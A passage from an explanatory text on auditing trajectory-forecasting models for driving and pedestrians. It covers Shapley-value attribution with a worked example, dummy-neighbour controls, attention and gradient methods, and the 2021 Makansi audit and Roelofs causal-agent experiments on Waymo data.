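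Retraining the model with agents randomly removed would include such inputs in its training data, but it would also produce a different model from the one being audited. A more practical check is to repeat the audit with a second removal method, as in the comparison on the basketball data. If the results differ, at least one method is measuring something other than the model's reliance on the removed input.

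### Dividing the accuracy with Shapley values

Deleting one input from the complete scene is misleading when inputs carry overlapping information. If the target's early braking and the waiting car's track both indicate that the target will stop, the model can lose either one without becoming less accurate, so both look useless. Shapley values address this by testing each input in every possible combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the reduction in error.

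Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $e(S)$ the model's error when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[e(S) - e(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

The bracket is the drop in error when $i$ is added to the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random ordering. The formula therefore gives the average drop in error when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Here, a positive value means that the input helps. Jost and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a helpful agent has a negative value in their results.

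Four properties distinguish this rule from every other way of dividing the total:

- The values add up to the whole improvement, $e(\varnothing) - e(N)$.
- An input that never changes the error in any combination gets zero.
- Two inputs with identical effects in every combination get equal values.
- If the error is a sum of two errors, the values are the sums of the corresponding values.

Applied papers often list slightly different properties for SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee developed to explain model outputs. *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022), which applies SHAP to recorded merging manoeuvres, lists local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the adding-up property for a single prediction, and missingness assigns zero to an absent input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes more in every combination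 of inputs, its SHAP value cannot fall. None of these properties helps the auditor choose a reference input, and the following example shows how much depends on that choice.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A forecaster predicts a moving car's path from that car's own history H, the track of a car A cutting in ahead of it, and the track of a parked car B. To remove H, the auditor replaces it with a motionless track.

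| Inputs present | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 m |
| H | 1.4 m |
| A | 5.8 m |
| B | 6.0 m |
| H and A | 0.8 m |
| H and B | 1.5 m |
| A and B | 5.8 m |
| H, A and B | 0.9 m |

Three inputs can arrive in six orders. The next table gives the fall in error, in metres, as each input arrives.

| Order | H | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, A, B | 4.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| H, B, A | 4.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| A, H, B | 5.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
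| A, B, H | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B, H, A | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B, A, H | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **4.75** | **0.40** | **−0.05** |

The averages add up to 5.1 m, the full improvement from 6.0 to 0.9 m. H accounts for 93% of it and A for 8%, while the parked car makes the forecast slightly worse.

Without the cutting-in car, the forecaster's error would be 1.5 m instead of 0.9 m, so A removes 40% of the error that the other two inputs leave. A's share looks minor, and the forecaster seems to rely almost entirely on the target's own motion, partly because H gets credit for correcting an unrealistic starting point in which a moving car is presented as parked. That starting point also lowers A's own value, because in half of the orders A is added while the target's track is still motionless, and a car cutting in ahead of a parked car changes very little.

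If the auditor instead replaces H with a constant-velocity track, the four errors with the real history stay the same. Suppose the errors without it are 2.0 m with no neighbours, 1.5 m with A, 2.0 m with B and 1.5 m with both. The same calculation then gives 0.60 m for H, 0.55 m for A and −0.05 m for B, a total of 1.1 m. The cutting-in car's share is now almost as large as that of the target's history, although the model and the scene have not changed.

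A third possibility is to leave H in place throughout and divide only what the neighbours add. A then gets 0.60 m and B gets −0.10 m, which add up to the 0.5 m by which the two neighbours together improve the forecast. Jost and colleagues also keep the targets' tracks fixed when they audit a model that predicts two interacting agents jointly. This seems the best of the three methods for judging neighbours, because it never measures their effect on the forecast for a target with a false history.

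The ratio between the attributions for a vehicle's own history and for its neighbours therefore means little without the reference input. Comparing neighbours with each other, or the same neighbour across models, is safer as long as the reference stays the same.

Shapley values also split the credit between inputs that carry the same information. If either of two inputs alone lowers the error from 2 to 1 m and adding the other has no further effect, each receives 0.5 m. In *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method of Makansi and colleagues to a Waymo forecaster and included the map and the traffic signs, mainly traffic lights. The map received the most credit, followed by the signs and the neighbours, and the vehicle's own history received the least. Liu and colleagues say the history ranks last because it is redundant and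 adds little once the model has the map. This overlap may well lower the history's value, but splitting the credit equally would not by itself put it below every other input.

### Estimating the values from sampled orderings

For each scene, an exact calculation needs one model run per combination of inputs, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ inputs. Three inputs require 8 runs, and 24 require almost 17 million.

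Jost and colleagues therefore point to ApproShapley, a 2009 method by Castro and colleagues that uses a random sample of orderings. For each sampled ordering, the auditor starts from the reference scene, adds one input at a time and runs the model after each addition. The average change from adding an input estimates its Shapley value. The changes within each ordering add up exactly to the total improvement, so the estimates do too. A hundred orderings of 24 inputs take about 2,400 runs. This is still considerable computation, and Jost and colleagues used only scenes with at most 24 agents for their attribution on Waymo.

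The standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sampled orderings. In the first version of the worked example, A contributes 0.6 m in half of the orderings and 0.2 m in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 m. After 100 sampled orderings, the standard error is 0.02 m, small compared with A's value of 0.40 m. For a neighbour whose true value is near zero, the same error can reverse the sign, so counting helpful and harmful agents takes more orderings than ranking the largest contributors. If the forecaster uses random noise to produce its paths, the auditor should reuse the same noise with and without the input, because otherwise some of the difference comes from the noise.

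### Combining scenes with different neighbours

The target's own history is present in every scene, so an auditor can simply average its value over a dataset. There is no such average for "the third neighbour", who is a cyclist in one scene and a lorry in the next. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene and average these maxima over all scenes:

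$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{scenes}}\Bigl[\max_{j}\, \phi_j\Bigr]$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours in the scene. This is the social interaction score. They chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours influence the target. If one neighbour out of 20 reduces the error by 0.6 m and the others have no effect, the average over neighbours is only 0.03 m, while the maximum is 0.6 m.

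However, the maximum is biased upward. Suppose no neighbour has any real effect, and the estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The highest of 5 estimates will average about 0.06 m, the highest of 20 about 0.09 m and the highest of 50 about 0.11 m. A model can therefore get a positive score without using its neighbours, and a crowded dataset will produce a higher score than a sparse one.

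Sampling more orderings reduces only part of this bias. A forecaster may shift its predicted path arbitrarily in response to every neighbour, and some of those shifts will land closer to the true path by chance. The maximum counts these chance improvements and ignores the neighbours that made the forecast worse. Because this bias raises the score, a score near zero is more convincing than a positive one.

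The bias also complicates the Waymo ranking by Liu and colleagues, who take the maximum for neighbours and traffic signs but the average for the map and the vehicle's own history. This favours neighbours and signs, and may partly explain why own history came last.

### The dummy neighbour as a control

To estimate how high the score would be by chance, Makansi and colleagues compare it with the Shapley value of the control agent, a dummy neighbour copied from another scene or time. If real neighbours score no higher than the dummy, information about them does not improve the model's predictions. The 2021 audit found that they scored no higher on the common benchmarks.

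The social interaction score is the highest value among many real neighbours, so comparing it with a single dummy is not quite fair. An auditor could instead add as many dummies as there are real neighbours and take the highest value among them. The two maxima would then have a similar upward bias, and their difference would be easier to interpret.

A dummy can also be relevant by accident. Makansi and colleagues note that a randomly placed pedestrian may still matter for avoiding collisions, and suggest keeping dummies away from the target. The problem is worse on roads. If the auditor copies a stationary car into the target's lane, a good forecaster should predict that the target will brake or steer around it. The recorded driver did neither, since the car wasn't there, so the sensible forecast counts as an error and the dummy gets a negative value. A low value for a nearby dummy is therefore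 poor evidence against a model. A dummy on a distant side street is a better control, although it is easier for the model to ignore.

### Attention weights as a shortcut

Many current forecasters and planners already compute an attention weight for every neighbour, so reading the weights requires no extra runs. Each weight measures how strongly the network mixes one agent's encoding into another's at a given layer. This differs from the agent's effect on the forecast, because later layers may discard what an earlier layer mixed in. The weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot show which neighbours make the forecast worse.

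The earlier work that Jost and colleagues cite against attention weights is Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied language-processing models. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation, and they proposed stricter tests for deciding when attention is informative. By their argument, attention may help explain a particular model's predictions, but researchers have to test that model to find out.

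Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran such a test on PlanT 2.0, using more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. They deleted each object in turn and called it relevant if its deletion changed the plan by more than the thresholds described above. They then checked whether the attention weights identified the same objects, using three methods to score them: taking the weights of the last layer only, adding up the weights from all layers and attention heads, and multiplying the weights across layers to follow information through the network. For each method, they ranked the objects by score and looked for a sharp drop that would separate the relevant objects from the rest.

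No method found all the relevant objects, and the last layer alone did worst. The table gives results for the summed weights. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention found, and precision is the share of objects attention picked that were relevant. Each is reported at the setting where it was highest, and precision is measured in scenes where attention picked one object.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision |
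|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects mattered, attention identified about half of them. In one intersection scene, it identified the car directly ahead, which was already leaving the junction, but missed a car crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this focus on the car ahead comes from training, since PlanT learned to imitate a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. On a straight single-lane road, this focus gives excellent recall but poor precision, because the car ahead is the obvious candidate and is selected whether or not it affects the plan.

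The precision figures probably make attention look somewhat worse than it is. If two pedestrians are crossing and either one would make the car stop, deleting only one changes nothing, so the test classifies both as irrelevant. The high thresholds add to this by excluding moderate effects. But neither problem explains why attention missed the crossing car, because deleting that car clearly changed the plan.

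Earlier evidence on PlanT was more favourable. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe a test of the original version in which its developers made a rule-based driver react only to the object with the highest attention. Choosing objects by attention worked well for avoiding collisions, which shows that the chosen object was often important for safety. It doesn't show that PlanT itself based its plan on that object.

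### Gradients and relevance propagation

Schöller and colleagues used gradients to compare the time steps of a pedestrian's history. Gradients take little computation, since one backward pass through the network covers all inputs, but they measure only how the forecast responds to very small changes in the scene. An input that the forecast depends on can therefore have a gradient of zero, which is known as saturation. If a forecaster predicts a full stop because a van is blocking the lane 5 m ahead, moving the van by 10 cm has no effect, so the gradient is zero, although removing the van would change the forecast completely.

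Gradient methods are popular for images, where they produce saliency maps that highlight influential pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps change when the network's weights are randomised or the network is trained on shuffled labels. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, many methods failed because their maps resembled the output of an edge detector and depended on neither the model nor the data. Plain gradients passed the main tests, but guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals on the way back, did not. Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the image tasks themselves might have caused some of the similarity between maps. The basic test is still useful for forecasters, because attributions that look the same for a trained forecaster and an untrained copy with random weights contain no information about what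 the forecaster learned.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. It avoids saturation because it works with finite contributions instead of local slopes. According to Makansi and colleagues, however, two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions because their internal calculations differ. This is a serious drawback when comparing forecasters with different architectures.

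Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the quantity to explain, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real scene. The auditor approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps. In the example of the van, the line passes through points where the van begins to matter and the gradients are not zero. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Makansi and colleagues describe the method as a variant of Shapley values. The amount of computation depends on the number of steps and not on $2^n$, which is a large advantage in crowded scenes. But like Shapley values, the method depends on a reference input, and the points along the line can be physically meaningless,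 such as an object halfway between a car and nothing.

Lu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to VectorNet, a graph-based forecaster that predicted three seconds from one second of history. They set $F$ to the negative squared error, so the attributions concern accuracy. They tested two copies of the network on the same American intersection, one trained on a Chinese expressway and the other on an American roundabout. For the expressway copy, the target's own track received 68% of the attribution, the other agents 28% and the map 4%. For the roundabout copy, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. The difference in the map's share fits the training data, since forecasting on an expressway requires little knowledge of bends and junctions. The neighbours' share of more than a quarter is harder to interpret. The model may use their tracks well, or the attribution may come from a strong response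 to the noise in the reference. Lu and colleagues did not run a dummy-neighbour control, which could distinguish these explanations. In one of their failed forecasts, the network gave high importance to an irrelevant vehicle and neglected the edge of the road.

For models that take camera images as input, integrated gradients assign a value to each pixel. *TuringPAI* (2026) computes maps of these values for the paths planned by two versions of a seven-camera driving model. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. All three are plausibly relevant to the turn, but the comparison covers only two scenes, and a highlighted cyclist is not evidence that the planned path would change without the cyclist. Testing that would require removing the cyclist from the images and running the model again.

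## The 2021 audit that found forecasters using only past motion

Makansi and colleagues released their audit in October 2021 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2022. They tested some of the most accurate forecasters of the time using Shapley values, a motionless reference track and a dummy neighbour. In the abstract, they conclude that these models are "unable to reason about interactions" on standard benchmarks and use only the target's past trajectory. The experiments support the narrower claim that the models trained on these benchmarks were about as accurate without neighbours as with them.

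The preprint and the published version report the same errors. The published version adds a retraining experiment, a test of learned interaction graphs and a longer explanation of why basketball gave a different result.

### The audited models

Social-STGCNN is a graph network that forecasts pedestrians' paths. PECNet predicts where a person will end up, then fills in the path, using attention to combine information about neighbours. Trajectron++ predicts a probability distribution over the future paths of vehicles and pedestrians.

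*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gave neighbours a much smaller part of the network than the target's own history. The model sums the states of all neighbours of one type, such as all pedestrians, and passes the sum through a recurrent network with 8 hidden units, while the network for the target's own history has 32. Summing the states loses detail. For example, in coordinates centred on the target, two cars 10 m ahead have the same summed position as one car 20 m ahead.

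Makansi and colleagues therefore also built Trajectron++Edge, a variant that encodes each neighbour separately. If Trajectron++ ignored neighbours only because it added them together, the variant should use them. The variant also has a deeper history encoder, so any difference between the two models may not be due only to the separate encoding.

The original Trajectron++ results did not establish how much the model relied on neighbours. Salzmann and colleagues described ETH-UCY as rich in interactions and reported low errors on it. On nuScenes, they tested the model with and without vehicle dynamics, the map and the ego vehicle's planned path, but they never tested it without neighbours.

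The audit tested both versions of Trajectron++ on all four datasets, Social-STGCNN only on ETH-UCY, and PECNet only on the Stanford Drone Dataset and SportVU. Of the four datasets, only nuScenes was recorded from cars, and its Shapley values are averaged over different types of road user. The evidence about driving forecasters therefore comes from one dataset and two closely related models.

### Three datasets where neighbours made almost no difference

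On ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes, the target's own past motion contributed most to accuracy. The social interaction score was close to zero, and a dummy neighbour scored almost the same as the real ones. This null result is more convincing because the test compared the best of many real neighbours with a single dummy, which favours the real ones.

Makansi and colleagues also removed all neighbours at once from the trained models' inputs. In each cell of the table, the first number is the error with neighbours and the second is the error without them. Units differ between datasets. PECNet's errors on Stanford Drone are in pixels, while Trajectron++'s are in metres.

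| Data | Model | minADE | minFDE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.76 | −1.05 → −0.95 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.52 | −0.33 → −0.33 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.49 → 0.50 | −0.39 → −0.41 |
| Stanford Drone | PECNet | 9.29 → 9.28 | 15.93 → 15.93 | |
| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++ | 1.35 → 1.35 | 2.05 → 2.07 | 1.76 → 1.75 |
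| Stanford Drone | Trajectron++Edge | 1.39 → 1.39 | 2.14 → 2.16 | 1.98 → 1.98 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.44 | −1.28 → −1.26 |
| SportVU | PECNet | 7.95 → 9.78 | 17.38 → 17.38 | |
| SportVU | Trajectron++ | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.31 → 8.98 | 5.99 → 6.77 |
| SportVU | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.22 → 11.18 | 5.97 → 7.19 |

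On the first three datasets, almost every change is 0.02 or less. The results give no spread across training runs, so increases or decreases that small are weak evidence of a real effect. The exception is Social-STGCNN, whose NLL rose by 0.10 when neighbours were removed, although its distance errors stayed the same. It typically gave the true path about 10% less probability density. This effect is small and minADE cannot detect it, but it doesn't fit the claim that the models use only past motion.

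On nuScenes, Trajectron++Edge, which has a separate edge for each neighbour, has a minADE of 0.26 m, compared with 0.49 m for Trajectron++. Its error is still 0.26 m when the neighbours are removed, so the improvement must have another source, perhaps the deeper history encoder. Researchers who saw only the benchmark scores could have credited the new treatment of neighbours.

The audit also required correcting an error in how the Trajectron++ code computed derivatives. The corrected model has a minADE of 0.30 m on ETH-UCY, whereas Salzmann and colleagues had reported about 0.2 m. Other differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. Still, velocities and accelerations are part of the target's own history, so the error affected the input that later received most of the attribution.

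The measurements also do not fully support the word "only" in the abstract, because they compared an agent's own history with its neighbours and did not cover the map. Makansi and colleagues suggest adding the map to the interaction graph as another node, so that a later audit could measure its contribution in the same way.

### Basketball as a positive control

Makansi and colleagues audited PECNet and both versions of Trajectron++ on SportVU to check whether the method and the models could produce a high score at all. They used 7,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing.

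They expected neighbours to matter in the SportVU basketball data for two reasons. First, basketball players constantly respond to opponents, teammates and the ball, while people in the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings mostly walk towards a destination and react to others only to avoid a collision. Second, SportVU has a much larger share of difficult scenes than ETH-UCY, meaning scenes where a Kalman filter, a standard method used here to extrapolate steady motion, made large errors. The second reason is weaker evidence of interaction, because a player's motion is also hard to extrapolate when he turns sharply for his own reasons.

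On SportVU, a player's own history still had the highest attribution, but neighbours clearly contributed, and much more than a dummy did. Removing neighbours raised Trajectron++'s minADE by 36% and the variant's by 57%. PECNet's minADE rose by 23% while its minFDE did not change, perhaps because neighbours affect how it fills in the path but not where it places the endpoint.

*Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) later found a similar contrast in a different pedestrian model, which separates the influence of people in the target's own group from that of everyone else. The features describing everyone else contributed exceptionally strongly on professional basketball data, which the paper attributes to the greater number of interactions in that data.

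The size of the SportVU effect is less certain than its existence. Each player has ten possible neighbours, and the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be too high, which may explain part of the gap between the top-scoring neighbour and the single dummy.

Some of the increase in error after deleting all neighbours may also occur because the input is unfamiliar, since no full basketball scene shows a player alone on the court. Retraining the model without neighbours would help separate this effect from the loss of information, but Makansi and colleagues report that test only for ETH-UCY.

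The two versions of Trajectron++ show that a larger attribution doesn't imply a better forecaster. With neighbours, the variant forecasts only slightly better, with an error of 4.78 against 4.86. Its error rises to 7.49 when neighbours are removed, compared with 6.62 for the other version, so it depends more on the other players.

Makansi and colleagues illustrate the method with two SportVU scenes forecast by the variant. In the first, the target's past motion is enough for a good prediction, and the other players have insignificant Shapley values. In the second, a counter-attack, the target's past motion is little help in predicting where he will go. Three players and the ball contribute most of the accuracy, while one player running in the opposite direction makes the forecast worse. The values match what a spectator might expect, but two chosen scenes don't show how often that happens.

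### Failure of the model or absence of signal

The basketball results contradict the broadest reading of "unable". The same architectures learned to use neighbours when trained on basketball, and Makansi and colleagues themselves say that existing methods have this capability. The models trained on pedestrians and traffic did not learn to do so, perhaps because their data contained little useful information about interactions or because training failed to extract it.

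For ETH-UCY, the evidence mostly suggests that neighbours' motion adds little useful information. Makansi and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ without neighbours, and its average minADE stayed at 0.30 m. The change was at most 0.01 m in four of the five scenes, and in the fifth, ETH, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.58 m without neighbours. Schöller and colleagues' networks likewise did not improve, even when given the neighbours' true future positions. Neither experiment is conclusive, because a network that cannot learn from neighbours would produce the same result even on data full of interactions.

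Trajectron++ normally links agents as interacting when they are close together. In another experiment, Makansi and colleagues replaced this rule with a graph that the network learns during training, and tested three settings for how common links should be. On one ETH-UCY scene, the learned graphs gave errors of 0.31 to 0.32 m, and deleting their links after training lowered all three errors to 0.30 m. They present this as further evidence that models do not learn social interaction on such benchmarks. The result also suggests that neighbours did influence these particular models' forecasts, making them slightly worse.

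*Who Walks With You Matters* tests a more recent pedestrian model on the same data. It adds a person walking towards the target in a scene from Zara1, one of the ETH-UCY recordings, and the predicted path bends away from its earlier course. This shows that the model responds to a neighbour in one edited scene. Whether the new forecast is more accurate cannot be tested, because the added person was never there.

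For nuScenes, a failure of the model is more plausible. The language-model forecaster of Liu and colleagues had a 15% lower error over six seconds with neighbours than without, although part of that gain may reflect road layout. Salzmann and colleagues also found that giving Trajectron++ the ego vehicle's future path reduced distance errors for other vehicles but slightly worsened the negative log-likelihood. Road users' movements in nuScenes therefore seem to be linked, although a forecaster would not normally have the ego vehicle's future path.

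The audit's set-up may also have hidden a real effect of other road users. Salzmann and colleagues trained Trajectron++ to predict only three seconds ahead on nuScenes. If the audit kept that horizon, another driver had little time to alter the target's path. Averaging the errors over all scenes and rounding them to two decimals make the effect of rare interactions even harder to see.

A stronger test would have compared interactive traffic scenes with ordinary ones and retrained the vehicle forecaster without neighbours. Without those comparisons, the nuScenes result shows that neighbours added almost nothing to these models' average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether better training would have made the neighbours useful.

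### What the scores can reveal about real influence

Makansi and colleagues relate their method to Granger's test of whether one time series influences another. Granger's reasoning compares the best possible predictions with and without an input, always keeping everything else, whereas the audit removes inputs from one trained model and averages over many combinations of the rest. The connection is therefore loose, and even a strict Granger test depends on three assumptions:

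- Influence takes time, so no road user affects another within the same time step. nuScenes records positions every half second, and a driver who reacts within that interval appears to react instantly.
- No unobserved factor affects both road users. If two cars brake for a red light that the model cannot see, the first car's braking helps to predict the second's without causing it.
- The prediction uses all the information in the observed past. A trained forecaster may fall far short of this.

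A positive Shapley value indicates real influence only if the first two assumptions hold, and a value near zero indicates no influence only if the third holds. The third is the hardest to defend here, because the audit was meant to test whether the models had learned to use that information.

The accuracy gained by adding a variable to a prediction can badly understate that variable's influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of two series of zeros and ones, X and Y, which each copy the other's previous value at every step. Each series fully determines the other. But Y's next value also equals its own value two steps earlier, because X copied that value in between, so adding X to a prediction based on Y's past doesn't improve accuracy.

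With perfect copying, an observer could not distinguish this system from two series that never interact. Janzing and colleagues therefore let each copy fail occasionally. If 1% of copies are wrong, X's influence on Y is about 0.92 bits by their formulas, out of a maximum of 1, but including X improves the prediction of Y by only about 0.06 bits. Two drivers who keep matching each other's speed could produce a similar pattern, since each driver's own history would already contain most of the other's influence.

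The higher figure comes from randomising X instead of excluding it. Janzing and colleagues cut the link from X to Y, feed Y random values from X's usual distribution, and measure how much the system's behaviour changes. This is why Makansi and colleagues compared deletion with random replacement, and the small difference they found supports their choice of deletion.

But that check tests the trained model, so it can't show whether the people in the recordings influenced each other. If a forecaster uses only the target's own past, deleting or randomising a neighbour won't change its output, even if that neighbour strongly influenced the target in reality. The check also used basketball data, where the model did use neighbours, rather than the three datasets with scores near zero.

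The original designs in this audit all date from 2020, and later audits of newer forecasters reached different conclusions. Jost and colleagues report that neighbours affect the newer models' accuracy, but the helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel. Cancellation alone is unlikely to explain the 2021 result, because the social interaction score keeps only the most helpful neighbour in each scene and was still close to zero.

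## Checking reliance against human judgement of which agents matter

A high attribution score shows that a neighbour improved the forecasts, but not that the neighbour influenced the target. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes two cars that move almost identically until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A forecaster that had learned to predict the turning car by copying the other car's motion would be accurate up to the junction and then miss the turn. A self-driving car that relied on this forecast could collide with the turning car. Shapley values would credit the copied car in every scene where copying worked.

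This is why Roelofs and colleagues used human judgement as an outside standard, with the ego vehicle as the target.

### How people labelled the causal agents

Roelofs and colleagues labelled the Waymo Open Motion Dataset's validation scenes, which researchers use to test models, not train them. Labellers viewed each 20-second recording in a 3D display with camera images and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that was causal at any time. The instructions defined a causal agent as one "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". This included agents that a driver would allow for because of what they were likely to do, even if they never did it.

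Roelofs and colleagues had five people label each scene and counted an agent as causal if any of them marked it. They also told labellers to mark an agent if they were unsure. They wanted to delete the unmarked agents and assume that the ego vehicle would still have driven the same way. Missing a causal agent would break that assumption, whereas marking an irrelevant one would only leave it in the scene.

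On average, the labellers marked 13% of the agents in a scene. The mean distance from the ego vehicle was 28.4 m for these agents and 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists usually share the road with the ego vehicle, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on pavements.

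All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% had only one vote. The "non-causal" label is therefore more reliable, since all five people had to pass over the agent, while "causal" often means only that somebody thought the agent might matter. The causal labels are also less reliable because they apply to whole 20-second recordings, and the forecasters were tested on 9.1-second examples cut from them. A pedestrian who affected the ego vehicle only near the end of a recording would still count as causal in an example from its beginning.

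The labels are less inclusive of indirect influence. If the ego vehicle is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes, each car behind it can be forced to brake in turn, including the ego vehicle. Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle. The other four could then count as non-causal, although a forecaster could use the first car's braking to predict early that the ego vehicle will slow down.

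### Four ways to remove agents

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of each scene. They removed agents by flagging their tracks as missing at every time step, and checked that each forecaster ignored tracks with this flag.

- **Non-causal:** they removed every agent that no labeller had marked.
- **Equal number:** they removed randomly chosen non-causal agents, as many as the scene had causal ones.
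- **Static:** they removed agents that had moved no more than 0.1 m, such as parked cars. This requires no labels, but some static agents are causal.
- **Causal:** they removed every marked agent and kept the rest.

They tested six models based on the recurrent network MultiPath++ and the attention-based networks Scene Transformer and Wayformer. Three of the models, one per network, were trained to predict only the ego vehicle. The other three, one version of MultiPath++ and the marginal and joint versions of Scene Transformer, were trained on all agents.

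Each model predicted six paths, and the researchers averaged minADE over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. They then calculated the average absolute change over $n$ scenes:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{removed}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right|$$

The MultiPath++ results show why the absolute value is necessary. Removing all non-causal agents raised the model's average minADE by only 0.019 m, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, but the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 m. Scenes where the forecast got worse therefore added 0.080 m to the overall average, and scenes where it improved subtracted 0.061 m.

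### What happened when agents disappeared

The table gives the original minADE and its average absolute change for each removal, in metres. The percentages express the change after removing non-causal agents as a share of the original error.

| Model | Original minADE | Non-causal removed | Equal number removed | Static removed | Causal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.141 (37.5%) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.153 |
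| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.067 (26.8%) | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.101 (25.7%) | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.122 |
| MultiPath++, trained on all agents | 0.900 | 0.226 (25.1%) | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 | 0.081 (26.6%) | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.091 |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.170 (34.5%) | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.207 |
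| Average | | 0.131 | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.145 |

Removing the agents that labellers had judged non-causal changed the error by 25% to 38%, although by that judgement it should have had no effect. Removing the causal agents had only a slightly larger effect. The error changed little in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than 1 m, and occasionally by up to 8 m. Mean average precision fell for all six models, for example from 0.554 to 0.524 for MultiPath++.

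However, removing causal agents had 2.2 to 4.1 times as much effect as removing the same number of non-causal agents, depending on the model. The researchers compared equal numbers because there are far more non-causal agents, so removing all of those alters the scene much more. Part of the difference in effect could come from distance, since a forecaster that gave more weight to nearby agents would also respond more to the causal ones. Matching the removed agents by distance as well as number would test this.

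The changes in average error also suggest that the causal agents were useful. Across the six models, removing the causal agents raised the average error by 0.042 m. Removing all the non-causal agents raised it by 0.021 m, and removing only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones raised it by 0.003 m. Removing static agents barely changed the average, because the error rose in some models and fell in all three versions of Scene Transformer.

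Even so, removing the causal agents, which supposedly influenced the recorded path, made MultiPath++'s forecast more accurate in 42.7% of scenes. This can happen because the labels include many agents that only might have mattered. For example, if a pedestrian waits at the kerb and never steps out, a forecaster that predicts the ego vehicle will slow down will be more accurate when the pedestrian is removed. The error also fell in 43.0% of scenes without the non-causal agents, 49.6% with the equal-number removal and 51.0% without the static agents. The last two removals were about as likely to improve a forecast as to make it worse.

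### Comparing the predicted paths without the true one

minADE depends on a single recorded future, although the ego vehicle could reasonably have driven in several ways. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted paths directly with those from the altered scene. They drew each set of six paths on a grid of 0.5 m squares and calculated

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{squares that both sets of paths cross}}{\text{squares that at least one set crosses}}$$

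IoU stands for intersection over union. If the original paths cross 200 squares, the new paths cross 180, and 150 squares are in both sets, the union is 230 squares and the IoU is 150/230, or about 0.65. An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap.

This measure gave broadly the same result as minADE. The forecasts changed least when the researchers removed as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, and much more when they removed all the causal agents or all the non-causal ones. The large effect of non-causal agents is therefore not just a side effect of comparing every forecast with one true path.

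The overlap measure ignores speeds and probabilities, though. Suppose that in one predicted path, the ego vehicle waits two seconds before crossing a junction. If removing another car makes the ego vehicle cross immediately in that prediction and reach the same point, the IoU stays at 1, even though the change could determine whether two cars collide.

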